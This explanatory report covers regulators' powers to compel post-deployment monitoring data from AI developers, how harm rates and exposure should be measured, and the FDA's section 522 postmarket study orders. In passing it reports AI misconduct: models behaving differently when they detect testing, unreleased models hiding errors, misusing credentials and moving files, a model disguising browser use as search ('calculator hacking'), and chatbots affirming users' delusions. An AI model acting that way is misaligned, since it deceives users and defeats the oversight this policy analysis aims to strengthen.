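# Legal power to require post-deployment monitoring data from AI developers

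## What is post-deployment monitoring data, and why would a regulator need to compel it?

Post-deployment monitoring means measuring how an artificial intelligence (AI) system behaves, and how it affects people, after it has entered use. The data range from the number of conversations people have with a chatbot to a hospital's record of a patient who followed the chatbot's advice and was harmed. AI developers hold much of the data, cloud providers and businesses that build products on AI models hold some, and nobody records the rest. A government agency can ask for existing data, but it can order a company to hand data over, or to start recording them, only if a legislature has given it the power to do so. American regulators of medical devices and road vehicles already order manufacturers to supply evidence about products on the market, but comparable authority over AI is newer and less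 settled.

### What testing before release leaves out

Before releasing a model, developers test it by asking it set questions and paying people to provoke it into dangerous answers. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), explains why this is not enough. A model may answer the same prompt differently each time, and testers work in controlled settings that leave out most of what real users do. Some models have also detected that they were being tested, so they may behave differently in ordinary use.

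Suppose a developer puts 5,000 medical questions to its chatbot and doctors approve 99% of the answers. The developer still does not know how many users will ask about drug doses, how they will phrase their questions, or how many will act on a wrong answer without checking it.

The system can also change after the test. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) found that none of the nine companies it studied gave outsiders the means to match the models now in service to the models described in the companies' published safety tests. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, kept the name deepseek-chat in continuous service from May 2024 while moving through several versions of the model behind it. The study used only public documents and ordinary customer access, so the companies may well keep internal records that would show whether the models match. An agency with authority to demand those records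 could use them to check.

Rao and colleagues wanted to know what practitioners measure once a system is live, and what stops them. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation held three workshops in April and May 2025, with 33 people from federal agencies at one, 26 outside experts at another and 157 participants at the largest. The team also reviewed 87 papers, and two reviewers sorted the remarks and excerpts by theme. They arrived at six categories of monitoring:

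- functionality: whether the system continues to work as intended
- operational: whether the service stays consistent across its infrastructure
- human factors: how people and the system interact, and how good and how transparent the output is
- security: where the system is open to attack and misuse
- compliance: whether it meets the relevant laws, standards and guidelines
- large-scale impacts: its wide downstream effects, including effects on human flourishing

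None of the six categories is specifically for injury. A case in which bad medical advice harmed a user could fall under functionality, human factors or large-scale impacts, and Rao and colleagues treat incident tracking as a method that cuts across all six. Their findings reflect what informed people think, based partly on the hosts' notes from unrecorded meetings, and do not measure how common any given obstacle is.

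### Who holds the data, and who cannot see them

Several companies may stand between a model and the person who uses it. A developer trains the model, a host runs it on servers, and an application developer builds a product around it. OpenAI fills all three roles for its chatbot ChatGPT, but Duolingo built a language-teaching product on OpenAI's GPT-4, and the French developer Mistral has offered a model through Microsoft's cloud.

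A hosted model runs on servers that its developer or a cloud provider controls, so requests to it pass through their systems. An open-weight model has parameters (the numbers that training produces) that people can download and run without contacting the developer. Someone who runs one on a private machine may leave no usage data with any company.

*The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) divides post-deployment data into three kinds: model integration and usage, application use, and incidents and impacts. It refines a scheme from *Safe beyond sale* (Stein and Dunlop, June 2024).

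Integration and usage data show which products rely on a model, in which industries and regions, and how heavily. Companies that host models usually hold these data, because every request to a hosted model passes through their servers. The data include exposure, which is the amount of use in which a harm could occur, such as miles driven or conversations held. Exposure is the denominator of any harm rate, so forty injuries in a million conversations is a rate a thousand times higher than forty in a billion. Regulators and the public mostly see survey estimates, such as the US Census Bureau's figures on how many businesses use AI. A developer whose model runs on another firm's servers may see little more.

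Application-use data show what people do with a finished product, such as screening job applicants, asking about a rash, or having the system browse the web for them. The application developer normally has the most complete data. Much of it is telemetry, which a product records about its own operation and sends to its maker. The host processes the same traffic, but its customers expect confidentiality, and contracts or privacy law may stop it from sharing logs. The original developer may therefore not know how its own model is being used. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that IBM and Writer, which sell mainly to other businesses, said they lacked information from those customers about how much people use their models and for what.

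Incident and impact data cover adverse events, near-misses and slower effects on things like employment. Nobody in the supply chain collects these data simply by running the service. If a user is injured, the developer learns of it only if the user, a doctor or a relative complains, or a journalist writes about it. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) concludes that no single actor can see every sign of harm. It cites an analysis of incidents in generative-AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the cases. Such incidents tend to leave traces on the provider's machines, but an injury at home does not, so automated monitors probably miss a larger share of injuries.

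To learn how often a product hurts people, an agency may need a count of injuries from hospitals or users, a count of conversations from a host, and a way to link both to the same model version. Stein and colleagues call this "interconnected" monitoring. Participants in the NIST workshops described an ecosystem far from this. Some did not know where to report a model's misbehaviour, as opposed to an ordinary security flaw.

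### Four powers to obtain the data

A regulator might have any of four powers over a hypothetical company that makes a health chatbot and runs it on its own servers. The names for these powers are shorthand, and a single statute can grant more than one.

1. *Production power* is authority to demand records or answers that a firm already has. The regulator orders the company to hand over last year's complaint log. If the company kept no log, the order yields nothing.
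2. *Reporting power* is authority to demand recurring reports of future events. The company must report each serious incident within five days. A serious incident is an event grave enough to trigger a legal duty to report, and each law sets its own threshold. The company can report only what reaches it, so a user who is hurt and tells nobody does not appear.
3. *Study power* is authority to order a firm to generate evidence that does not yet exist. The company must measure how often its advice causes injury, for instance by following a sample of consenting users for six months and asking what they did and what happened to them.
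4. *Design power* is authority to require that a product be built to record specified data. The company must make the chatbot log every conversation in which it recommends a dose, together with the model version that answered and any safety filter that intervened.

Each power has a different weakness, and they work better in combination. If a design rule makes a company keep a log this year, a production order can collect it next year, and a study may be impossible without it. Stein and colleagues warn that a duty to publish misuse statistics may give a company reason to detect less misuse, since a company that searches hard will have more to report than a careless rival. Adding a study order reduces that incentive, because the regulator decides what the company must look for.

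All four powers also work only if the regulator knows whom to address. For models that a developer uses only internally, *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes a circular problem in which the regulator cannot demand facts about a system's computing power, capabilities and uses until it has shown that a law applies, but whether the law applies depends on those facts. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) accordingly includes usage among the four categories of information that developers should disclose about such models.

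### Would voluntary disclosure be enough?

An agency that relies on voluntary cooperation needs no new statute, can change its questions as the technology changes, and spares companies the cost of formal compliance. Stein and colleagues acknowledge these advantages. They note that the British and American AI safety institutes had already agreed with leading developers to test models before release, and suggest extending such agreements to data from actual use. Companies may cooperate more readily, though, with an agency that also has the power to compel them. Britain's Office for National Statistics uses both approaches. It receives aggregated data from payment firms, and it can compel businesses to answer its surveys under the Digital Economy Act 2017.

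Companies can also move faster than legislatures. On September 5, 2026, Constantin reported that OpenAI had acknowledged an incident involving a German wiki (*OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, 2026). The company had signed a European Union code of practice with reporting deadlines, but the deadlines did not cover that kind of event. Eleven days later, it published six more cases and introduced a process for staff to report safety issues internally (Fried and Sabin, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, 2026). But OpenAI decided what to publish. The six cases involved unreleased models that hid errors, misused credentials or moved files online during training and evaluation (Kanchwala, *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls Out Formal Reporting Framework*), so they do not show how a released product affects its users.

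The best evidence on selective publication comes from Wan and colleagues, who score developers against 100 indicators of transparency. In 2025, the thirteen companies scored earned on average 25% of the available points for usage data and 29% for impact. Six earned nothing for usage data, and none gave detailed statistics on how much people use its flagship model. One company, Writer, earned full marks for usage data, but for some indicators the team awards a point to a company that admits it lacks the information and names who has it, so a high score doesn't always mean that a company published figures. The average overall score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025, though the two aren't directly comparable because 55 of the indicators were new and the team had made some of the others stricter. Seven of the 23 companies that the team approached in 2025 submitted reports, down from 14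 the year before.

Competition explains some of this reluctance to disclose. Participants in the NIST workshops cited a "lack of incentives to report incidents", and one observed that customers will not pay for monitoring as an extra feature unless they already want it. A company that publishes the injuries linked to its products while its rivals stay silent will look like the dangerous one. Near-misses are even harder to obtain, because outsiders may not know they happened. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insurance for AI, considers NASA's voluntary reporting scheme for aviation safety a success, but concludes that no amount of persuasion is likely to make AI developers share near-misses that could damage their reputations. The index scores are consistent with that prediction.

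Even candid companies may count incidents differently because definitions vary. Suppose the health chatbot recommends ten times the proper dose and a pharmacist catches the error. Sidhu and colleagues compare the definitions in use. On their reading, the AI Incident Database, a public archive, would accept this as an incident because it includes near-harm. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development's definition of an incident and the EU AI Act's definition of a serious incident both require actual harm. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced models, covers some events in which nobody is hurt, such as a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring and thereby materially raising catastrophic risk, but it would not cover the dosing error. Two firms could each publish an honest total under different definitions, and a reader could not tell whose product was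 safer.

This seems a stronger reason for compulsion than any suspicion of bad faith, because no firm can fix it alone. The California legislature gave a similar reason in SB 53, finding that not all developers were providing "consistent and sufficient" reporting (reproduced in *OmniCompliance-100K*, 2026). *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) observes that voluntary initiatives currently do most of the incident reporting. It recommends mandatory standard disclosures, with deadlines from 24 hours for the most serious events to 15 days for the least serious, and suggests that reports also describe the system and the setting in which it was used.

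Compulsion also has drawbacks. Companies must pay to comply, figures on use by industry or region can expose commercial plans to competitors, and chat logs contain private information. Stein and colleagues also point out that an agency has to know enough to make a targeted request. If it orders the chatbot maker to send in "all incidents" without defining "incident" or asking how many conversations took place, it will receive reports but be unable to calculate how often incidents occur.

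## What must be reported to show how often an AI system causes harm?

An agency that knows the number of harms and the exposure for the same period can calculate a harm rate:

harm rate = harms ÷ exposure

A harm rate is the number of harms divided by the amount of use, and both are hard to measure accurately. Companies can count only the harms that somebody notices, and they can measure use in several units that produce very different rates.

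### Harms that nobody detects

Suppose two firms run competing health chatbots and file these figures:

| | Firm A | Firm B |
|---|---|---|
| Reported harms | 400 | 100 |
| Conversations | 100 million | 50 million |
| Reported rate per million | 4 | 2 |
| Share of harms detected | 80% | 10% |
| Estimated total harms | 500 | 1,000 |
| Corrected rate per million | 5 | 20 |

On the reported figures, firm B looks twice as safe as firm A. But firm B finds only a tenth of the harms its product causes, and after correction its rate is four times as high. The correction is:

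corrected rate = reported harms ÷ (share detected × exposure)

If firm B improved its monitoring and caught 20% of harms next year, its reported rate would double even though its product had not changed.

The share of harms detected is hard to measure because a firm can't count the ones it missed. It can estimate that number by having people read a random sample of the conversations that raised no alarm. For firm B, about 18 in every million of those conversations involve a missed harm, so reviewers who read 100,000 transcripts would expect to find about two. Even after all that reading, the estimate would be unreliable, and some injuries leave no trace in the transcript.

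Epidemiologists also use capture-recapture, which estimates a total from the overlap between two lists. Suppose hospitals list 200 people harmed by firm B's chatbot, and 20 of them also appear among the firm's 100 reports. The firm reported 10% of the hospitals' cases, so its 100 reports imply about 1,000 harms in total. This works only if being on one list doesn't make a case more likely to be on the other. Severe injuries probably appear on both lists more often, which makes the overlap too large and the estimated total too small.

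A rough estimate of the detection rate may still be enough to show which firm's system causes harm more often. If firm B detects between 5% and 20% of harms, its corrected rate is between 10 and 40 per million, at least twice firm A's 5.

User complaints are a particularly poor way to detect some harms. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined conversations with Claude, the chatbot of the American developer Anthropic, for exchanges that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions, such as the chatbot confirming a delusion about government surveillance. Among conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a thumbs-up more often than average. A company that waited for complaints would miss many of these cases.

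### False alarms and zero counts

Nobody can read 100 million conversations, so companies use classifiers, which are AI models that sort conversations into harmful and harmless. A classifier's sensitivity is the share of harmful conversations that it flags, and its specificity is the share of harmless conversations that it does not flag.

If a problem occurs in 0.15% of cases, a classifier with 90% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity flags 1,350 of the 1,500 real cases in every million. It also flags 0.1% of the 998,500 harmless cases, or about 999. That makes about 2,349 flags, or 0.23% of all cases, and about 43% of the flags are false. If the problem were ten times rarer, 88% would be false. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) compares this to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more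 healthy people than sick ones.

An agency can undo the distortion if it knows how accurate the classifier is:

true share = (flagged share − (1 − specificity)) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With the numbers above, this recovers the true share of 0.15%. If the company had mismeasured its specificity and reported 99.95%, the same number of flags would give an estimate of 0.21%. That error of 0.05 percentage points raises the estimate by more than a third, so the agency needs to know how the company measured specificity and on how many cases.

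Published margins of error usually leave out classifier error. Sharma and colleagues estimate that 0.048% of conversations showed signs that a user had actually taken on a distorted belief, with a 95% interval from 0.045% to 0.052%. That interval covers only sampling error. The team checked its classifier against human ratings, and more than 95% of the classifier's ratings fell within one severity level of the human rating. This is good agreement, but a classifier that rated moderate cases as severe would pass the same check, and a few such errors could noticeably inflate a category as small as "severe".

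If a company checks n randomly chosen conversations and finds no harm, the true rate of harm could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the true rate is p, the chance of finding no harm in n conversations is (1 − p)^n. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

So a firm that finds no harms in 10,000 conversations has ruled out rates above 300 per million, but there could still be up to 30,000 harms in 100 million conversations. To rule out a rate above firm A's 5 per million, it would need to review 600,000 conversations and find no harms. If its reviewers recognise only half of the harms they read, it would need to review 1.2 million.

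### Users, conversations, messages or hours

OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that around 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. It also estimated that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. The second figure measures messages rather than users and uses a looser definition.

Journalists interpreted the first figure, 0.15%, differently. Dawn's *Over a million people every week show ‘suicidal intent’ on ChatGPT* applies it to more than 800 million weekly users and gets about 1.2 million people. *ChatGPT*, an article on the German technology site heise, treats it as a share of weekly conversations and gets 1.2 million conversations. Converting one count into the other requires the number of conversations per user, which OpenAI's post doesn't give.

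The gap can be large. Imagine a chatbot with a million weekly users, each of whom holds ten conversations of twenty messages and spends two hours on them in total. If 1,500 users each have one dangerous conversation containing ten dangerous messages, the company could truthfully report any of these:

- 1,500 per million users
- 750 per million hours
- 150 per million conversations
- 75 per million messages

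If the company then redesigned the product so that everyone sent twice as many harmless messages, the message rate would fall by about half, even though the same number of people would be in danger.

The period a rate covers also matters, because a weekly figure of 0.15% could mean that the same small group is in crisis all year or that different people are in crisis each week. If the user base is stable, the yearly share could be anywhere from 0.15% to 7.8%.

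The best unit to count depends on the harm. For a wrong drug dose, the conversation seems about right. Harm that builds up slowly has to be counted by person. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes risks that become visible only when someone reads several separate conversations together. Test results also suggest that a company that grades one message at a time could miss failures that develop over a conversation. Anthropic reported in December 2025 that its model Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6% of single messages involving clear risk of suicide or self-harm, but in only 86% of scenarios that ran over several messages. The tests differed in difficulty, and their scores aren't rates of harm in use.

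### Estimating a rate from public data

In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) tried to estimate harm rates without access to company records. Their work provides a useful method and shows how much an outsider has to guess.

They first put the question in a fixed form, "Among [S] that [O], how many [R] per [T]?", where S is the subject at risk, O is the opportunity for harm, R is the risk event to count, and T is the timeframe. In their main case, they consider conversations in which US users seek support from a chatbot about suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and ask in how many of these per calendar year the chatbot encourages self-harm or fails to discourage it. They count each bad reply, whether or not it led to an injury.

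The analyst then grades the evidence for harm and for exposure in four tiers. Tier 1 is direct measurement from an authoritative source, such as crash filings. Tier 2 is a combination of partial sources, and Tier 3 is a plausible range given by experts. In Tier 4, the analyst gives no estimate because the range spans more than a factor of 100 or the experts can't agree. The analyst bases confidence in the result on whichever of the two estimates has weaker evidence.

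Finally they compare two periods and sort the result into one of four trajectories:

- escalating: harm per use rises, and exposure rises or holds steady
- mitigating: exposure rises, but harm per use falls or holds steady
- concentrating: exposure falls, but harm per use rises or holds steady
- receding: harm per use falls, and exposure falls or holds steady

If the evidence can't settle the direction of either trend, they call the case unclassifiable.

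For the self-harm case they had to build everything from Tier 2 sources, in three steps.

1. They took published counts of ChatGPT's weekly users, 140 million in January 2024 and about 850 million in December 2025. They scaled these up to the whole market using ChatGPT's share of web traffic, and assumed that 18% of users were American. This gave about 34 million weekly US chatbot users at the start and 243 million at the end.
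2. They applied OpenAI's 0.15% to those users each week, which gave about 4 million relevant conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. This is the exposure.
3. They multiplied by the share of undesired replies, which they put at 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. This gave 2.4 million harmful conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025.

The estimated rate therefore fell from about 60% to 33%, while the number of harmful conversations rose by two-thirds. (The paper prints the division for this fall upside down, as 3/1.7, but its answer of about 0.55 is right.) Mengesha and colleagues classify the case as mitigating. An agency needs both figures, because it would conclude from the total alone that chatbots were becoming more dangerous, and might overlook the extra 1.6 million harmful conversations if it looked only at the rate.

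These levels look much too high. The 60%, 20% and 8% come from OpenAI's tests on difficult conversations, which the company chose because they were likely to provoke bad replies. OpenAI warns that the error rates are "not representative of average production traffic". The team also applied one company's figures to the whole market, including services such as Character.AI, whose personas tend to agree with users and are popular with teenagers. By 2025, ChatGPT's share of users had fallen to around 60%, so the team was extrapolating to more of the market than before.

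A less obvious weakness of the trend is that the fall from 60% to 33% only restates OpenAI's test scores. The team calculated harm by multiplying exposure by the share of undesired replies, so dividing harm by exposure gives that share back, averaged over the year's traffic. The proportional fall would still be correct if the tests exaggerated failure by the same factor for every model, but nobody outside the company can check whether the factor was the same.

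To account for uncertainty in the result, Mengesha and colleagues assume that the true harm figures lie between half and double their estimates, and that their exposure figures are right to within a factor of 1.5. A simulation under these assumptions gives a weight of 58.6% to mitigating, 31.6% to unclassifiable and 9.8% to escalating. The 58.6% isn't the probability that the rate fell, because their method moves weight to "unclassifiable" whenever the direction of a trend is in doubt. Before that adjustment, the same inputs give mitigating a little over 80%. Both numbers depend on uncertainty factors that the team chose by judgment.

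Incident databases would not have been a substitute. A search of the AI Incident Database found two matching entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025. Only six of the twelve concerned individual people, and the other six were safety tests and general warnings.

The method works better when a regulator has already collected one of the two numbers. For automated vehicles, American federal filings provided the crash counts, 537 in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025, but not the mileage, which had to be estimated from industry figures. On that estimate, crashes fell from about 9.4 to 5.4 per million miles, and the simulation put 91% of the weight on mitigating.

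### Rates that developers published in 2026

Developers can avoid most of this guesswork because they hold the conversations. Sharma and colleagues, a team of four that includes two Anthropic researchers, analysed 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. They found severe potential for distorting the user's sense of reality in 0.076% of them, and signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis, in about one in 300. They found actual distortion of beliefs in 0.048% and of actions in 0.018%. The team thinks these last two figures are probably lower bounds, because users who act on bad advice and regret it may not return to tell the chatbot.

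Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, report OpenAI's own measurements across 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Before a release, they take real conversations with an older model, have the new model write the next reply, and count how often it misbehaves. After the release they count again in real traffic. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives the median error of these forecasts as a factor of 1.5, but some misses were much bigger. For GPT-5.4, the team forecast 1.7 cases of "calculator hacking" per 100,000 replies and later measured 35.2. (The model was using a web browser as a calculator while presenting this to the user as a search.)

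These rates are far better evidence than anything an outsider could assemble, but a regulator would still have trouble using them. Sharma and colleagues counted conversations and OpenAI's researchers counted replies, under different definitions, so the two companies' rates can't be compared. Williams and colleagues left out business customers, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and users who had not agreed to let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. Most of their categories describe what the model did and don't establish whether anyone was hurt.

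A sample can also be too small to measure rare failures. OpenAI states that its method can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million. OpenAI also adds half a case to every count so that its ratios stay finite. This is reasonable statistics, but it means that a reported rate can be slightly above zero even when no cases were found, so a regulator should ask for the raw counts.

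### Compared with what, how severe, and for whom

A rate of harm among users can include harm the product didn't cause. People have suicidal thoughts whether or not they use a chatbot, and with hundreds of millions of users, some will be in crisis in any week. OpenAI's 0.15% therefore measures how many people might need a good reply, but doesn't show whether ChatGPT made anyone's condition worse.

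Measuring how much harm a product causes requires a baseline, which is the rate of harm that would have occurred without it. If 12 in 100,000 patients who ask a chatbot about doses suffer a medication injury, compared with 10 in 100,000 similar patients who don't ask, the chatbot accounts for at most about 2 of the 12 injuries. Finding similar patients is hard because people who consult a chatbot about their medicines may be sicker to begin with. The comparison can also favour the product. Mengesha and colleagues point out that a full account of automated vehicles would subtract the crashes that human drivers would have had on the same trips.

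Reports of harm need to record severity separately. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) follows international safety guidance that defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. A single total counts a rash and a death equally. An agency could weight them, for example by counting a death as a thousand rashes, but the result would then depend on the weights. Reporting a separate rate for each level of severity avoids choosing weights, but each rate is based on fewer cases and so has a wider margin of error.

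Averages can also hide the people most at risk. Sharma and colleagues found moderate or severe potential for distortion in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, 5% of those about health and wellness, and under 1% of those about software development. Software development made up about 40% of all conversations. If programmers doubled their use and nothing else changed, the overall rate would fall, but vulnerable users would be no safer.

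Harm to teenagers is harder to measure. Mengesha and colleagues note that most of the prominent suicide cases involving chatbots concern teenagers, but Anthropic requires its users to be adults, so its figures are unlikely to show much about minors. To break the figures down by age, companies must know or infer users' ages, which raises privacy problems that aggregation can only partly solve.

### Deliberate misuse

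Harm per conversation is a poor measure of fraud and hacking, which don't increase with ordinary use the way crashes increase with miles driven. If criminals use a chatbot to defraud 50 people in a year when it holds 100 million conversations, and 50 more in a year when it holds 200 million, the rate per conversation halves but the public is no safer. The rate should be measured against the number of attempted attacks, but attackers don't report the attempts that fail.

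Mengesha and colleagues tried to estimate rates for AI-assisted cyberattacks on large financial firms and for investment scams that use deepfakes, and concluded that both were unclassifiable. In the cyberattack data they used, breaches at large financial firms fell from 117 to 50 between two years while breaches across the whole sector rose from 927 to 1,300, and they attributed the fall to noise. The FBI received about 73,000 complaints of investment fraud in 2025, of which about 4,400 mentioned AI. Victims may not know whether AI was involved, and older survey research suggests that fewer than 5% of victims of mass-market fraud complain to a government body or consumer bureau.

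Developers can still count how many attempts they detect, how many they block, how many succeed and how many victims are known. A regulator can usefully ask for these counts, but it should not divide them by total conversations.

### The fields a reporting order would need

Existing incident forms omit most of this information. Sidhu and colleagues propose a template that records the model version and the number of people affected, and the reporter marks each number as known, estimated or unknown. But the template has no field for exposure. An incident report describes one event, while exposure includes all the conversations in which nothing went wrong. An order would therefore need to require regular reports, perhaps quarterly, in addition to reports of individual incidents.

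A reporting requirement would also need a rule for counting incidents. Sidhu and colleagues leave open whether a recurring failure is one incident or many. If a faulty update gives 3,000 people the same wrong dose, an investigator looking for the cause would count one incident, while an analyst calculating a rate would count up to 3,000 harms. The simplest solution is to collect both the number of incidents and the number of harms.

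For each product and model version, the regular return would need these fields:

| Field | What the company enters |
|---|---|
| System | Product, model version, and the dates each version was in service |
| Exposure | Users, conversations, messages and hours in the period |
| Coverage | Any traffic left out, such as business customers or temporary chats |
| Harms | Raw counts of incidents and of people harmed, by severity, under the agency's definitions, including zeros |
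| Source | How each harm came to light: classifier, complaint, hospital, press |
| Sample | How many cases the company checked and how it chose them |
| Classifier accuracy | Sensitivity and specificity, with the number of cases used to measure them |
| Missed harms | Estimated share of harms detected, with a range and the method |
| Subgroups | Harms and exposure by age group and type of use |
| Baseline | The rate for the previous version or for comparable people who don't use the product |
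| Misuse | Attempts detected, blocked and successful, and known victims |
| Certainty | Whether each number is known, estimated or unknown |
| Changes in method | Results from the old and new methods on the same sample |

The last row matters because OpenAI warns that its future figures may not be comparable with its past ones as its tools change.

A company that hosts its own model could fill in much of the exposure row from its server logs. No log contains the data for the rows on missed harms and the baseline. To complete those, the company would have to carry out an audit or a study, and the agency would need the power to order one.

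## What can the medical-device regulator order a manufacturer to study after sale?

Since 1990, Section 522 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has let the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) order a manufacturer to gather new evidence about a medical device already on sale. It is the clearest working example of a power to order studies. The FDA has ordered hundreds of these studies, but manufacturers have finished only a small share of them.

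### The terms of a 522 order

The FDA sorts medical devices into three classes by risk. Class I holds simple products such as bandages, class II includes electrocardiographs and powered bone drills, and class III includes pacemakers. Section 522, which stands in the U.S. Code under the heading *Postmarket surveillance*, covers classes II and III. The FDA can issue a 522 order for a device in those classes if any one of four conditions holds:

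- a failure of the device would be reasonably likely to have serious consequences for health
- the FDA expects significant use in children, which it takes to include anyone under 22
- the device is for implantation in the body for more than a year
- the device sustains or supports life, and is for use outside hospitals and similar facilities

The FDA can order a study without showing that the device has hurt anyone, whether on the day it allows the device onto the market or decades later. Its guidance to manufacturers, *Postmarket Surveillance Under Section 522* (2022), describes how staff decide. The concern may come from injury reports, a recall or a published study. Staff then have to state the public health question the study would answer, and check whether existing data, a changed label or a recall would address it instead.

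Once the order goes out, the procedure runs as follows.

1. The manufacturer submits a plan within 30 days. The plan gives the number of subjects, the outcomes to measure, any comparison group, the source of the data and the length of follow-up.
2. The FDA has 60 days to decide whether the person running the study is qualified and whether the plan will produce useful data. It can approve the plan, demand changes or reject it.
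3. The manufacturer begins within 15 months of the order, a deadline that Congress added in 2012. For a clinical study, the FDA normally counts the first enrolled patient as the beginning. It recommends enrolling half the patients within 21 months and all of them within 24.
4. The manufacturer normally reports every six months for two years and then once a year, and files a final report within three months of collecting the last data.

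The FDA can require a manufacturer to conduct up to 36 months of prospective surveillance, which means collecting data from that point forward. A longer period requires the manufacturer's agreement or, if the two sides can't agree, a formal dispute process. For children's devices, the FDA can order a longer study on its own authority if it needs the time to see how the device affects growth and development.

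A manufacturer that ignores an order commits a prohibited act, and its device becomes "misbranded". The FDA can respond with seizure, an injunction, prosecution or civil fines. The manufacturer can dispute the order, and the device doesn't count as in violation during the dispute unless public health requires it. A manufacturer that takes the device off the market must still continue the study unless the FDA releases it from that duty.

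### Why the FDA can demand clinical studies

The 1990 version of section 522 automatically required surveillance for certain devices and gave the FDA little freedom over the form of the study. In 1997, Congress replaced the automatic duty with the discretion the FDA has now. It also changed some terms, including "protocol" to "plan" and "investigator" to "designated person". When the FDA proposed rules to implement the change, two commenters argued that the new wording removed the agency's authority to require clinical studies.

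The FDA (2002) rejected this reading in its final rule. It argued that Congress had addressed the burden on manufacturers by capping studies at three years and had not prohibited clinical studies. The agency expected to need prospective clinical data in about 10% of cases, and rarely if ever a double-blind trial. In the other cases, analyzing existing databases, complaints or published literature would be enough. The agency estimated the three-year cost at $358,000 for a study that collected its own clinical data, $163,000 for one that used existing databases and $68,000 for a literature search. One commenter thought the estimate for clinical studies was far too low.

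For that price, a manufacturer could examine 300 patients twice a year for three years. Those 1,800 observations would be enough to detect a harm that occurs in two per thousand. The rule of three limits such a study, as it limits audits of chatbot conversations. Detecting a harm that occurs once in 10,000 observations would take about 30,000, and the FDA agreed that a plan of that size would be unrealistic.

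Rare harms need a different method, which the FDA illustrated with a heart valve it had approved in 1979. Surgeons implanted 5,000 of the valves in the first year, 11,000 in the second and 14,000 in the third. Two failed in the first year, three in the second and seven in the third. Checking every recipient twice a year would have produced 102,000 observations over the three years, against 12 failures, or one per 8,500 observations. A clinical study of 300 patients would almost certainly have missed the problem, but a registry of every recipient would have detected it. Nobody had reported failures in similar valves over the same period.

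The manufacturer sold the valve for eight years. By 1999, 462 of the 82,000 valves had failed and 300 people had died. The FDA calculated that stopping sales after the third year would have prevented 52,000 implants and about 190 deaths. This assumes that the agency would have acted on 12 failures in 30,000 patients, which seems more likely in hindsight.

### Other sources of evidence about devices

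Separately from section 522, the FDA can require a post-approval study as a condition of approving a device (FDA's *Post-Approval Studies Program*). The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, compared the two powers in *FDA Ordered Postmarket Studies to Better Understand Safety Issues* (2015). Post-approval studies have no statutory time limit, and one was designed to follow breast-implant patients for ten years. But the FDA can require them only for devices that go through premarket approval, its most demanding review, or a special route for rare diseases. About 29 devices took one of these routes in 2014.

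In the same year, the FDA cleared more than 2,500 devices through an easier route, 510(k) clearance, in which the manufacturer shows that a new device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The FDA can't order post-approval studies of these devices, but it can issue 522 orders for those that meet the conditions. About 94% of the section 522 studies that GAO examined were of devices cleared this way.

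Under the FDA's reporting power, manufacturers must tell the agency about deaths and serious injuries that their devices may have caused. These adverse-event reports don't show how many patients the device was used on, so a change in their total is hard to interpret. For example, doctors pass tubes called duodenoscopes down the throat to treat the bile ducts and pancreas. Reports of infections linked to these tubes peaked at 250 in 2015 and fell below 100 in 2017, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Duodenoscope contamination rates higher than expected, says FDA*. Hospitals might have been cleaning the tubes better, using them less, or reporting fewer of the infections that occurred. By contrast, one stated aim of a 522 study is to find the actual rate of an adverse event that the agency anticipates.

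European law routinely requires manufacturers to report exposure data. Under Article 86 of the EU Medical Device Regulation, manufacturers of all but the lowest-risk devices must write periodic safety update reports, at least annually for the higher-risk classes and at least every two years for class IIa. Each report must include sales volume, an estimate of the size and characteristics of the population using the device and, "where practicable", how often people use it.

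The sales figure is more useful for some products than for others. One implant sold is roughly one patient exposed, but a hospital might use a duodenoscope on 50 patients a year or on 500. A chatbot's subscriber count would have the same weakness, and usage frequency would matter most. Article 86 gives the manufacturer some discretion to decide that usage frequency is impracticable to collect, but a developer that hosts its own model could hardly make that argument.

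### How many of the studies were finished

GAO examined the 392 studies that the FDA ordered under section 522 between May 2008 and February 2015. This was their status at the end of that period:

| Status in February 2015 | Studies |
|---|---|
| Completed | 8 |
| Ongoing and on schedule | 21 |
| Ongoing but delayed | 19 |
| Consolidated into another study | 108 |
| Terminated, for example because the question was no longer relevant | 95 |
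| Withdrawn because public data had answered the question | 12 |
| Other, for example because the device was no longer on sale | 129 |

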